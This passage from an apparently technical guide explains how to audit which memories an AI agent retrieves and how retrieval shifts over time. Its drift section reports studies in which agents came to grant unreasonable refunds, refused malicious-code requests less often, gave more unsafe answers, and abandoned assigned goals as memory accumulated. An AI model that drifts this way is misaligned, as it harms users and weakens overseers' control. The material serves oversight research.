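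Pan and colleagues analyse a correction called inverted softmax, which needs only a bank of sample queries, $B$. It lowers an entry's score according to how well the entry matches the whole bank:

$$s'(q, x) = q \cdot x - \tau \ln \sum_{b \in B} \exp\left(\frac{b \cdot x}{\tau}\right)$$

The setting $\tau$ controls how much the best-matching bank queries outweigh the others in the sum. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.1, the bank holds three queries, one each about disks, email and billing, and a user asks when the backups run. The similarities in this example are invented.

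| Entry | Similarity to the query | Similarity to each bank query | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overview of the whole project | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.01 |
| Backups start at 2 am | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| The old tape drive is in the basement | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.39 |

The correction moves the overview from first place to last, as the auditor wanted. But it also ranks the tape drive note above the right answer, because nothing in the bank resembles that note. The example exaggerates a real weakness. Pan and colleagues found that both inverted softmax and a variant of their own performed worse when the bank differed greatly from the stored items. They added a second bank of items like the stored ones and report consistent improvements across image, video and audio search.

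Inverted softmax evens out the chance that each item is retrieved. That may suit image search, where each picture typically has its own captions, but some of an agent's notes should be retrieved more often than others. If the query bank is a copy of last month's queries and a third of them concern disk space, the correction lowers the disk notes' scores because they are relevant to so many queries. A bank with equal numbers of queries per topic reduces this problem. To measure the loss of relevance, the auditor can run each important entry's own probes before and after the correction and count how many no longer retrieve it.

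### Scores for recency and importance

Many retrievers, including the one in NVIDIA's game-playing agents, add other considerations to similarity. The best-known formula comes from Generative Agents, a 2023 system in which language models played characters in a simulated town. Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Unbiased Collective Memory for Efficient LLM-Based Agentic 6G Cross-Domain Management*, call it the de facto default. It ranks memories by a weighted sum:

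$$\text{score} = w_1 \cdot \text{recency} + w_2 \cdot \text{importance} + w_3 \cdot \text{relevance}$$

Importance adds the same amount to an entry's score on every query. If all three parts of the score range from 0 to 1 and have equal weights, a note with an importance of 0.9 has a 0.5 advantage over one with 0.4 before the other two parts are counted. In the build-server example, the first and third entries differed in similarity by only 0.03, so a careless importance rating could easily outweigh relevance.

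Recency can be just as powerful, even when its weight looks small. Yuan and colleagues combine a keyword search and an embedding search by adding 1/(60 + rank) from each list, and then add a bonus for recent sessions:

$$\text{bonus} = 0.005 \cdot e^{-\text{age in days}/30}$$

The 0.005 bonus for newer sessions can override a confident match, although it is described as a tie-breaker that never does. The stated reason is that 0.005 is much less than the highest possible combined score of about 0.033, but the combined scores lie close together. A session that ranks first in both lists gets 2/61, or 0.0328, and one that ranks 11th in both gets 2/71, or 0.0282. If the first session is six months old and the other is from today, the bonus puts the newer one ahead by raising its score to 0.0332.

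The bonus had a small overall effect on LongMemEval, raising the share of correct answers from 24.8% to 25.4%, a difference of three questions in 500. Scores on questions that combined several sessions were 5.26 points higher when the bonus faded over 120 days or more instead of 30, presumably because some of the sessions needed to answer them were old.

When a ranking formula combines similarity, recency and importance, an auditor can test each part by setting its weight to zero and ranking the entries again for the logged queries. If a note drops from 40 deliveries to 12 without importance, its importance rating accounts for 28 of the 40. This test requires the log to record the three scores separately, as well as the total. If one part has too much influence, its weight can be reduced, but it is often worth keeping some weight on recency because it helps the retriever choose between old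 and new versions of a fact.

### Entries that gain from being read

In Generative Agents, a memory's recency depends partly on when the system last read it. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (Orogat, 2026) notes that reading a memory updates its recency, so each retrieval makes the next one more likely.

Orogat argues that memory systems should more often strengthen an entry when a search retrieves it. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks about a project deadline every week, but the searches don't change the entry. When the store fills up, the system deletes the deadline because the entry is old, but keeps a trivial note about lunch. If each search had strengthened the deadline entry, the system would have kept it.

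Strengthening can also preserve an accidental lead. Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory V3.3*, describes a system for coding agents in which the strength of a memory includes a term for the number of times the system has accessed it:

$$S = \alpha \ln(1 + a) + \text{terms for importance, confirmation and emotion}$$

Here $a$ is the access count. The logarithm makes early accesses add more than later ones. Suppose a simpler retriever adds 0.05 × ln(1 + $a$) directly to each entry's similarity and returns one entry at a time. Notes A and B both concern disk space, and neither has been delivered before.

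| Request | Similarity of A | Bonus for A | Total for A | Total for B | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.79 | A |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.035 | 0.815 | 0.81 | A |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.055 | 0.825 | 0.82 | A |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.069 | 0.829 | 0.82 | A |

B matches three of the four requests better but never reaches the model, because A scored 0.01 higher on the first. To be retrieved for the fifth request, B would have to exceed A's similarity by more than 0.08, and after 100 deliveries of A, by more than 0.23. If the bonus depends on the time since the last reading instead of the number of readings, A's advantage has a ceiling, because the bonus is largest immediately after a reading. Song and Cai's retrieval controls showed the same tendency on a larger scale.

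In Bhardwaj's system, a memory's strength determines how quickly it fades, and the system deletes memories that have faded enough. In a 30-day simulation of 170 facts, facts accessed every day ended up 6.7 times as strong as facts accessed once, which the system had deleted. But Bhardwaj fixed the access schedule in advance and gave the daily facts higher importance and more confirmations. The simulation therefore shows how the formula responds to uneven use, but it doesn't measure how much unevenness the formula creates.

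What the agent writes to memory can add to the feedback. Chergui and colleagues simulated a mobile network in which two agents negotiate over energy and delay using a shared memory. They argue that if the retriever favours past successes, the agents act on a one-sided record and then under-record their later failures. Changing the ranking can correct this only if the failures are still in memory.

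Feedback appears in the log as a growing gap between two entries' total scores while their similarities stay about the same. To confirm it, an auditor can swap the access counts of A and B on a copy of the store and replay the requests. If B now ranks above A, the lead came from the entries' history, not their content. The obvious fix is to remove or cap the access term in the ranking, but Orogat's deadline would then lose its protection. A sensible compromise is to use access counts when deciding what to delete but not what to return.

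### Duplicates and outdated versions

Retrieval returns only the k highest-scoring entries, so entries about the same thing can displace one another. Orogat gives the example of a store that holds "Deadline: March 15" twice and "Deadline UPDATED: April 20" once. The two copies are equally similar to any query, so they rank next to each other. If k is 2 and the copies score slightly higher than the update, the agent does not see the new date.

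*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measures how often an outdated version of a fact ranks above the current one. The benchmark contains 892 facts from Wikidata that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete played for. A memory system receives each version of a fact as a sentence, in date order, and then a question about the current one, such as "Which team does Peter Sagan currently play for?" The question matches the old and new sentences about equally well, because both name Sagan. The dates are stored with the sentences but aren't part of the text.

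Murshed tuned the systems on 424 of the facts and tested them on the other 468. When a system kept every sentence and ranked by cosine similarity, a stale version came first 53.0% of the time, the current version 46.4%, and a sentence about something else in the rest. Each fact had about two versions, so the retriever did about as well as a random choice between them. Every fact in the test had changed at least once, so the error rate across all of an agent's queries would be lower.

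Murshed then tried several repairs and gave the top five results to two language models, Qwen2.5 14B and GLM-4.6, to see whether they could answer the question.

| Method | Current version ranked first | Old and current versions both in the top five | Correct answers, Qwen | Correct answers, GLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything, rank by cosine | 46.4% | 97.4% | 55.8% | 61.1% |
| Reorder the top two by date | 92.5% | 97.4% | 32.9% | 67.7% |
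| Overwrite a sufficiently similar entry | 85.9% | 13.7% | 87.4% | 87.2% |
| Overwrite an entry with the same full name | 97.2% | 0% | 97.9% | 97.4% |

Reordering by date doubled the number of correct first results but lowered Qwen's score by 22.9 points. The old version was still in the input, and Qwen seems to have been sensitive to the order, because reversing it produced a gain of 13.9 points instead. In another comparison, two methods returned the same sentence first for all 468 questions, but only one also removed old versions. Qwen answered 98.3% of the questions correctly with that method and 32.7% with the other. An auditor who checks only whether the agent retrieved the right entry would miss this difference.

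Showing the year beside each sentence solved most of the problem without deleting anything. Qwen then answered 95.9% correctly from the plain cosine results. This works only if the store has reliable dates and the host includes them in the input.

Overwriting depends on recognising that two sentences describe the same fact. When later sentences used a short form of the name, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", the current version ranked first only 16.9% of the time with name matching and 51.3% with similarity. Murshed also warns that overwriting destroys history, which an auditor may need, and that a wrong merge can't be undone. Marking old versions as invalid avoids this, but the search has to use the marks. In a test on 150 facts, the memory system Graphiti marked most outdated facts correctly, but its default search didn't use the marks and ranked the current version first only 34.7%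 of the time. Putting valid facts first raised this to 83.3%.

In the log, competing versions appear among the candidates with nearly equal scores, and small changes in wording alter which ranks first. An auditor can test for crowding by removing the suspected competing versions from a copy of the store and replaying the queries. If the missing entry then reaches the top k, those versions were crowding it out, but if unrelated entries fill the places instead, the entry is missing for another reason.

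StaleBench also gives a reason not to remove recency from a ranking formula just to even out the counts. Adding recency to cosine similarity raised the share of questions for which the current version ranked first from 46.4% to 78.4%. Murshed's recency term uses the date of the fact. If it used the date of the last reading, every retrieval of an outdated version would raise that version's recency score.

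### Several causes at once

An entry's retrieval count can have more than one cause. In an invented example, a note about old build folders is delivered 40 times in 50 steps, and an auditor replays the same 50 queries, adding one change at a time.

| Change, in addition to those above | Deliveries of the note |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| Access counts held at zero | 27 |
| Importance and recency removed | 25 |
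| Different embedding model | 16 |
| Each distinct query counted once | 9 |

The replay without changes gives 40, as it should. If it didn't, the copy would differ from the live system and the other results would mean little. The largest drop comes from access counts, so the auditor would start with the feedback rule. The change of embedding model also matters, which suggests that the note is partly a hub. The last nine deliveries came from different questions, and reading those questions would show whether they were about build folders.

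The size of each drop depends on the order of the changes. A hub is retrieved more often early on, and a feedback rule then increases that advantage, so changing the embedding model first might have removed some of the 13 deliveries attributed to access counts in the table. The auditor can repeat the replays in a different order to see how much each drop changes.

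## Detecting shifts in retrieval over time

A retrieval shift is a change between two periods in how deliveries are spread across entries or groups of entries. Auditors look for these shifts because an agent can start to rely on different memories while its instructions and model stay the same. Chance, a new kind of task, or a software update can produce an apparent shift, so most of the work is ruling these out.

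### Setting up the comparison

The auditor should choose the two time windows to compare before looking at the counts, because anyone who tries enough pairs of dates will find two that differ by chance. Using whole weeks keeps the proportion of weekdays to weekend days the same in both windows. A session that runs past midnight on the last day belongs to the window in which it began.

Comparing each week with the one before can miss a slow change. Suppose the share of deliveries that go to the agent's own lessons rises by two percentage points a week. No single week looks unusual, but after 15 weeks the share has gone from 20% to 50%. Comparing each week with a fixed baseline, such as the first full month after launch, reveals the change. But the baseline goes out of date as users and projects change, so both comparisons are useful.

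Stores gain and lose entries between windows. Suppose that 40% of October's deliveries went to entries written since September, and that the older entries kept their proportions to one another. Every old entry's share has then fallen by two-fifths, although the retriever ranks the old entries against each other as before. The auditor can keep these two facts apart with two figures:

- the share of October's deliveries that went to new entries (40%)
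- the shift among entries eligible in both windows, after rescaling their shares to add up to 100% (zero in this case)

A third figure worth reporting is the share of September's deliveries that came from entries since deleted. Edited entries need a separate list, which the auditor can make by comparing content hashes.

Most stores have too many entries and too few deliveries to compare two time windows entry by entry. Grouping entries by type (instruction, fact, lesson), source (conversation, tool result, imported document) or author gives larger counts. Grouping by author is probably the most useful for oversight, because it shows how much of the memory in the model's input the agent wrote itself. If a language model assigns the labels, the same version has to label both windows, or a change in labelling will look like a change in retrieval.

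Counting deliveries by group can also hide a shift. If "ask before deleting files" drops from 30 deliveries to none while "the user prefers short status reports" gains 30, user instructions still make up the same share of deliveries. Audits should therefore count prohibitions and other important entries individually.

### Three measures of a shift

In this invented example from the build server, the auditor has grouped the deliveries of two months:

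| Group | September | October |
|---|---|---|
| User instructions | 50% | 20% |
| Task facts | 30% | 30% |
| The agent's own lessons | 20% | 50% |

The simplest measure is total variation distance. If $p_i$ is a group's share in the first window and $q_i$ its share in the second,

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i| = \frac{1}{2}(0.30 + 0 + 0.30) = 0.30$$

This means 30% of September's deliveries would have to move to another group to match October. The sum counts each move twice, once as a loss and once as a gain, so the formula halves it. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two windows have no group in common.

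Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each window with the average of the two, $m_i = (p_i + q_i)/2$:

$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

The average shares here are 35%, 30% and 35%. The first sum is

$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.35} + 0.3\log_2\frac{0.3}{0.3} + 0.2\log_2\frac{0.2}{0.35} = 0.257 + 0 - 0.161 = 0.096$$

The second sum has the same value because October's shares are September's in reverse order, so the divergence is 0.096 bits. This is the average amount of information a delivery's group provides about its month when the delivery is equally likely to come from either month. At the maximum of 1 bit, the month can always be determined from the group. The function in SciPy, a widely used Python library, returns the square root of the divergence and uses natural logarithms by default, which gives 0.26 for the same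 data.

Lenders use the population stability index to check whether loan applicants still resemble the people on whom a credit model was built:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i} = (-0.3)\ln 0.4 + 0 + 0.3\ln 2.5 = 0.55$$

By convention, an index below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change. The index is infinite if a group has no deliveries in one window and some in the other, so analysts add a small number to every count. The size of that number affects the index. A group that goes from 0 to 10 deliveries out of 1,000 adds about 0.03 to the index if analysts add 0.5 to each count, and about 0.09 if they add 0.001. Total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence stay finite when a count is zero, so they don't need this adjustment.

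The stability index responds strongly to changes in small groups. A group that grows from 1% to 4% adds 0.042 to the index, while one that grows from 50% to 53% adds less than 0.002. Both changes add the same amount to total variation. The index is therefore useful for groups that are rarely retrieved but very important, such as prohibitions, while total variation is easier to explain. All three measures give the same value if the months are swapped, so the auditor still needs the table of shares to see which group gained.

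### How much chance alone would produce

Two random samples from the same distribution almost never match exactly. Suppose the true shares are 50%, 30% and 20% in both months, and each delivery is an independent draw. The average total variation is then roughly as follows:

| Deliveries per month | Average total variation from chance |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 0.11 |
| 500 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 0.01 |

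With 50 deliveries a month, about one comparison in 20 would give a stability index above 0.24, which is close to the conventional threshold for a large change.

The problem is much worse for single entries. If 500 equally likely entries share 500 deliveries each month, the average total variation between two months is about 0.52, even though nothing has changed. Most entries have zero, one or two deliveries a month, and counts this small often differ by chance.

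Deliveries within a session are also correlated, and a permutation test can allow for this by shuffling whole sessions. The auditor computes the total variation between the two months, then randomly reassigns the sessions to two groups, keeping the original number of sessions in each, and computes the total variation between the groups. After several thousand shuffles, the p-value is the fraction of arrangements, including the real one, with a total variation at least as large as the real one.

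With eight sessions, it is possible to go through every arrangement. Suppose each session has 50 deliveries, and the auditor compares lessons with everything else. The numbers of lessons are:

| Month | Lessons delivered in each of four sessions | Share of all deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| September | 5, 5, 10, 20 | 20% |
| October | 5, 10, 40, 45 | 50% |

There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight sessions go in the first pile. In 24 of them, the two piles differ by at least 30 percentage points, so the p-value is 24/70, or 0.34. This high p-value is appropriate because two October sessions supplied 85 of that month's 100 lessons, which is weak evidence of a general change. If the auditor had shuffled the 400 deliveries one by one, the p-value would have been below one in a million.

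The same monthly totals can also be convincing evidence of a shift. If the September sessions had 8, 10, 10 and 12 lessons and the October sessions had 23, 25, 25 and 27, only the real arrangement and the one with the two months swapped would give a difference that large, so the p-value would be 2/70, or about 0.03. With three sessions a month, there are only 20 arrangements, so the p-value can't fall below 2/20, or 0.1, however large the shift is.

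Sessions can be related too. If one person accounts for half of them, it is safer to shuffle people instead of sessions. An auditor who tests every week at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms a year. In a very large log, a total variation of 0.01 may have a tiny p-value but no practical importance, so any report should include both the size of the shift and the p-value.

### Separating the causes of a shift

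A shift that is too large for chance may still have an ordinary explanation. The log often gives the first clue:

| Cause | Example | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks | Users start asking for database work | New queries, while old queries still return the same entries |
| Changed store | The agent writes 60 lessons | New identifiers or new content hashes among the deliveries |
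| New embedding model or index | The embedding model goes from version 4 to version 5 | A sudden change on the day the version number changes |
| Changed settings | k rises from 2 to 5 | More deliveries per step, or a new filter or weight |

The auditor can check whether a change in the mix of tasks caused the shift by comparing only sessions with the same kind of task. If the shift disappears, the change in mix caused it. The permutation test can also account for the mix by shuffling sessions only within each kind of task.

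A change in k, the number of items delivered per retrieval, can change the share of deliveries each type of memory receives, even if the ranking stays the same. If lessons usually rank third to fifth, raising k from 2 to 5 increases their share. The auditor can remove this effect by recomputing October's shares from the logged candidates with k set to 2.

Similarity scores from two embedding models aren't comparable, because each model maps text to vectors differently. The worst case is an unfinished upgrade that leaves half of the entries with old embeddings. If the old and new embeddings have the same number of dimensions, the search runs without an error and ranks the old half more or less at random.

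A more reliable way to separate the causes is to run a fixed probe set against dated snapshots of the store. If the queries, retriever and settings stay the same, any difference between two snapshots' results comes from the store. If the auditor instead keeps the snapshot and changes the embedding model, any difference comes from the model. Here, the auditor uses September's logged queries as the probes and changes one thing at a time (the shares are invented):

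| Queries | Store | Retriever and settings | Share of lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | September | September | 20% |
| September | October | September | 35% |
| September | October | October | 38% |
| October | October | October | 50% |

Changes to the store account for 15 of the 30 points, changes to the retriever and settings for 3, and changes to the queries for 12. The split depends somewhat on the order of the changes, as with the replays that explain a single entry's count.

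The 12 points for queries need a closer look because the agent may write its own queries. Suppose users keep asking for disk space, but the agent's searches change from "rules for freeing disk space" to "fastest way to free disk space". An earlier change in memory may have caused the new wording. Comparing users' original messages across the two months, as well as the queries, helps show whether the change began with the users.

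A replay that compares snapshots has to set its clock to each snapshot's date if the ranking includes recency. Otherwise, every entry in the older snapshot will look stale. Each snapshot also has to include access counts if the retriever uses them. Providers retire embedding models, so the auditor should save the embeddings of both the entries and the probes. Approximate indexes can return slightly different results after each rebuild, and replaying the same snapshot twice, with a rebuild in between, shows how large that effect is.

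Probe results don't show how often the agent searches or what the host cuts afterwards. *Always-On Agents* proposes a test protocol that also combines a stream of events with snapshots of an agent's state. The protocol scores whether the agent made the required changes and repairs to that state, not what the retriever returns.

### Experiments on drift through memory

If user instructions fall from 50% to 20% of retrieved memories and the agent's own lessons replace them, the shift may be a warning sign of goal drift or it may be harmless. It could be harmless if, for example, users give most of their instructions in the first month while the agent keeps collecting useful lessons as it works. To interpret the shift, an auditor would want to know whether such changes in retrieval usually come before changes in behaviour.

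Retrieval could plausibly shift through what *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) calls memory misevolution, in which an agent saves interactions that received good feedback and later retrieves similar ones to guide new decisions. If the feedback rewards the wrong behavior, the agent may come to repeat it.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a customer-service agent. For 100 rounds, one language model played customers, and the agent, a second model, answered them and saved the ratings it received. Every ten rounds, the agent also answered ten test requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when the rate of unsafe responses rose abruptly. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to favour refunds whatever the customer had asked.

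Ten test requests are few, but the sudden change matters for an auditor because a comparison of monthly shares could easily miss the effect of one new entry. The agent's prompt also included each action's past success rate, alongside examples of successes and failures. A success rate can change what the agent does even when it retrieves the same examples, so a log of entries alone would leave out part of the memory's influence.

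In another experiment, Shao and colleagues let a coding agent build up a memory of strategies over three rounds of ordinary programming problems. The agent refused 99.4% of 160 requests for malicious code before it had any memory, and 54.4% with the accumulated memory in its prompt. The rate of successful attacks, as judged by another model, rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

This is a large effect, but the two prompts differed in more than the memories. The second also told the agent that it could learn from earlier successes and use those strategies to complete the task, so some of the drop may come from that instruction. When Shao and colleagues told the agent to treat memories as references and decide independently, refusals rose to 66.9%, which suggests that the wording around the memories matters.

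Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, followed nine models through three rounds of related requests. The memory contained both correct and misleading entries from the start, and each answer went into it before the next round. In half of the runs, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and criticised caution. These are the average rates of unsafe responses across the nine models and two kinds of task, calculated from the results for each model:

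| Round | Without feedback | With biased feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 75% |
| 2 | 80% | 85% |
| 3 | 80% | 88% |

Two of the six averages in the paper's text are about four points lower than the averages calculated from its results for individual models. One is the 71.6% reported for the first round with feedback, which makes the later rise look steeper than it was.

The requests also differed between rounds, so memory may not explain all of the rise. Xie and colleagues ran two models on the tool-using tasks without memory, and the models' unsafe rates still rose, from 78% to 89% and from 77% to 88%. A comparison within the third round avoids this problem, and it shows that biased feedback added about eight percentage points. Memory had a much clearer effect on the question-answering tasks, where Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 67% of the first-round questions with the mixed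 memory and 27% without it.

*Inherited Goal Drift* tested agents with accumulated context and no memory store. The agents managed a simulated share portfolio with instructions to maximise profit, while messages urged them to cut emissions instead. Newer models kept to the goal almost perfectly over 30 steps. In other runs, they took over from an older model that had already drifted, with its 30 steps in their context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further in the next ten steps, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

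In a harder version, the agents had to pursue lower emissions for 32 steps and then switch to profit. Most of the models that took over recognised the new goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the shares left from the first phase. The study counts this as drift, but it might equally be a failure to complete the switch. An auditor could face the same doubt about a real agent.

None of these experiments reports how often each memory entry was delivered to the agent as behaviour changed. They measured refusals, unsafe answers or investments. The coding experiment put the whole accumulated memory into the prompt, and the trading agents had no retriever, so neither involved any selection to measure. The service agent did retrieve from memory, and repeating that simulation with a retrieval log would show whether the pattern of deliveries changed before round 60. Until someone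 runs such a test, a shift in retrieval is a reason to inspect the agent's behaviour, but the rates of false alarms and missed cases are unknown.

The size of a shift is also a poor guide to its danger. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models professional tasks along with irrelevant memories about the user's private life. The models changed 5% to 12% of the important tool settings for the worse when the memories were neutral, and 38% to 83% when they described an impatient or penny-pinching user. In a further test, a small proportion of such memories produced nearly the full effect. The scenarios were deliberately worst cases, and the study compared sets of memories rather than time periods. Still, a group of memories that rises from 0% to 10% of deliveries may matter more than one that rises from 30% to 50%.

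An audit that tracks only the entries on a sensitive topic may miss other text that shifts a model's position on it. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models political questions before and after the models read long texts. After reading, Grok 4 changed its stated position on 27.2% of the questions. Geng and colleagues then used embeddings to find the sentences closest to each question and masked up to 200 of them. This didn't consistently reduce the change in two models, which suggests that the rest of the text contributed too.

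### Drift with no retrieval shift

An agent's behaviour can also change while the distribution of deliveries stays the same, most clearly when someone, or the agent itself, rewrites an entry in place. If "Ask before deleting files" gradually becomes "Avoid deleting important files" but reaches the model just as often, every shift measure based on identifiers is zero.

Content hashes show that the text has changed, but not by how much. Lam and colleagues propose measuring the distance between the embedding of the current memory and that of a trusted reference record. This could help sort thousands of edits, but edits with small distances aren't always harmless. "Ask before deleting files" and "No need to ask before deleting files" share most of their words, so an embedding model may place them close together. For rules, a person or a language model should compare the two versions directly.

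Some distortion happens before a memory is first retrieved, and retrieval may be steady from then on. Dabas and colleagues found that memory systems often drop the context of a preference when they store it. A remark about buying cheap train tickets could become "the user prefers the cheapest option", which would then also apply to hospital software.

Other agents do not select which memories to retrieve. *PersistBench* (2026) notes that many deployed systems put all memories in the prompt. Each entry then has the same retrieval count per step, and its share of retrievals changes only when someone adds or removes entries. An auditor of these systems learns more from the edit history than from retrieval statistics.

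The standard for saving a memory can change too. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that a test can record every update and still miss drift if the criterion for selecting updates has also changed. Suppose an agent first saves a lesson only when all the tests pass, and later saves one whenever the user seems pleased. Both kinds count as "lessons", and lessons may stay at 20% of deliveries. An auditor can detect the change only if the log records why the agent saved each entry.

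Finally, the model may change, for example when a provider replaces it. The agent can then act differently even if it retrieves the same entries in the same proportions. Every record should therefore include the model's version, along with the versions of the retriever and the embedding model.

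## What retrieval counts say about the agent's behaviour

A retrieval count measures how often an entry reached the model, but not its influence, which is the effect it has on what the agent does. Suppose a note about old build folders reaches the build-server agent in 40 of 50 steps. In 25 of them the agent is answering email, so the note is irrelevant. In ten it has already listed the folders itself, so the note repeats what it can see. In four it reads the note and does something else. In the remaining step it deletes a folder because of the note, which it first received 12 steps earlier. The count would still be 40 if the note had guided every one of those steps.

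### How MemUse judges a delivered entry

MemUse's recorder ties each delivery to a model call but doesn't show what the agent did with the text. To find out, Xu and colleagues give the recorded run to a judge, a second language model that can search and read the run. The judge rates each entry in five ways:

| Rating | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Does the text apply to the task or the agent's current subgoal? | Yes, no |
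| Accuracy | Does the evidence confirm or refute it? | Corroborated, uncontradicted, contradicted |
| Novelty | Does it add to what the agent could already see? | Novel, confirming, redundant, undetermined |
| Influence | What did it demonstrably shape? | Acted on, selected, referenced, none, undetermined |
| Effect | Did the actions it shaped help? | Improved, no effect, harmed, undetermined |

"Selected" means that the agent used a preview only to open the full text, which then gets its own ratings. The judge rates the effect only for entries that the agent acted on.

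A match between an entry and a later action doesn't establish influence. In an example from the judge's instructions, an entry says that a function needs a delay between retries. It arrives at step 6, and at step 7 the agent adds the delay without mentioning the entry. If the agent had already planned the delay at step 4, the influence is "none". If it had only asked whether the retries needed a delay, the influence is "undetermined", because the record doesn't show whether the idea came from the agent or the entry. If it had only printed the code, the entry counts as acted on.

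The judge can credit an entry only with actions in that entry's credit window. The window opens when the entry arrives and closes when a later delivery of the same item replaces it, or at the end of the task. The judge follows the consequences of those actions to the end of the task, even after the window closes. To conclude that an entry had no influence, the judge must read the whole window, and a program checks that it did. In 627 of 15,271 judged spans, the judge initially reported little or no influence without having read the whole window, and the program sent the answer back.

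### Few entries led to an action

Xu and colleagues tested four configurations of the three memory systems described earlier. Mem0 ran both with and without a memory area shared across projects, but the agent never searched that area, so the two Mem0 configurations are close to repeats of each other. Each configuration ran four times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in Python projects, for a total of 8,000 runs, or episodes.

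| | MemGovern | Mem0, shared area | Mem0, no shared area | TencentDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant entries, average per span | 84.9% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 71.5% |
| Relevant entries left unused | 51.3% | 79.7% | 77.1% | 75.1% |
| Entries acted on | 112 | 121 | 160 | 321 |
| Helped | 84 | 86 | 108 | 143 |
| Harmed | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| No effect | 3 | 8 | 9 | 44 |
| Undetermined | 15 | 25 | 41 | 132 |

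Across all configurations, the agent acted on 714 of 172,194 judged entries, or about one in 240. Of the 714, 421 helped and 16 did harm. The agent first acted on 11.1% of the 714 at least five steps after they arrived. For 51.8%, it first acted after the step in which the entry arrived, so an auditor who looked only at the agent's immediate response would miss more than half of the uses.

The most frequently delivered text was rarely the most useful. The principles, document index and skill catalogue that TencentDB inserts into every model call made up 94.7% of its delivered text but only 5 of its 143 helpful entries. Full skill documents made up 2.0% of the text and 123 of the helpful entries. The block of principles was relevant in all 1,996 episodes where it appeared, but the agent acted on it in only nine. A ranking by delivery count would still put that block far above the skill documents.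 The catalogue, index and search previews led the agent to open fuller text 1,500 times, so an auditor should count previews and full texts separately.

Task success doesn't show whether memory influenced the agent either. The agent solved 72.7% to 73.4% of the tasks with memory and 73.0% without it. Of the 383 episodes with helpful memory, 89 still failed, and 5 of the 16 with harmful memory succeeded. In 71 episodes, the agent solved a task it had failed in all four runs without memory, but the judge found helpful memory in only six of them. Most of these gains probably came from ordinary variation between runs.

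An entry's accuracy also only weakly predicts its effect. Ten entries helped although the evidence contradicted their claims. In some cases, testing a suggested fix revealed the actual cause of the bug. The evidence contradicted only three of the 16 harmful entries. Another five contained irrelevant guidance that the agent followed.

These figures depend on the judge, and Xu and colleagues didn't measure how often its ratings match people's. The judge was also given the official fix for each task, which an auditor of a live agent wouldn't have. It couldn't determine the effect of 213 of the 714 entries (30%). MemGovern's results may be inflated, because some of its cards came from discussions of the same bugs that the benchmark tests. Three such cards account for 7 of its 84 helpful ratings.

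A rating of "none" means the judge found no evidence of influence, but some kinds of influence leave little evidence. Routine advice, such as running the tests, counts only if the agent uses a detail it could only have got from the entry. If an entry warns of a failure and the failure never happens, the judge can't count that as a benefit, so prohibitions are likely to look less useful than they are. For example, if the agent obeys "never send logs outside the company", the run contains no action for the judge to credit.

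### Correct values that agents don't use

In some tasks, a program can check whether the agent used its memory, without needing a judge. Mishra and Mishra (2026) built such tasks in *When Does Memory Help?* for customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. In one session, a simulated user states a fact, such as an agreed refund. In the hardest version, the user changes it in a later session, and a third session requires the agent to act on the latest value. Software checks that the value isn't available anywhere else. Agents without memory failed all of these tasks.

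With embedding search, the agent, which ran on gpt-4.1-mini, received the latest value in 55 sessions and acted on it in 30, an ignore rate of 45%. With a simpler keyword search, the rate was 53%. The term "ignore rate" is slightly misleading because the search often returned the old and new values together with nothing to show which was newer, so the agent may have used the old value in some of the 25 failures. A retrieval log would show the correct entry as delivered in all 55 sessions.

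Mishra and Mishra detected use with a program that searched the agent's tool calls for the value. The program agreed with a human annotator on 93 of 100 sampled sessions. In the other seven, the annotator found a use that the program had missed, usually because the agent had reformatted the value. The true ignore rate may therefore be somewhat lower than the measured rate.

An auditor can run the same search on ordinary logs that include tool calls. The search works for distinctive text, such as an address or a version number, but not for a general instruction like "be tactful with the finance team". The auditor also has to check that the value wasn't elsewhere in the agent's input, since a user may have repeated it.

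Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, found far fewer failures of this kind. They combined three ways of storing a conversation (raw excerpts, extracted facts and summaries) with three ways of searching it (embeddings, keywords, and a mixture of the two whose results a language model reorders). GPT-5-mini then answered 1,540 questions from LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations. Depending on the combination, retrieval failed on 11% to 46% of the questions, including cases where the store lacked the necessary detail. Only 4% to 8% were utilisation failures, where the search returned at least one relevant entry but the answer was wrong.

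Those are shares of all questions. Leaving out the retrieval failures raises the share of utilisation failures to 6% to 10%, still well below 45%. Irrelevant entries don't explain the difference, because 71% to 89% of the entries in this study were irrelevant too.

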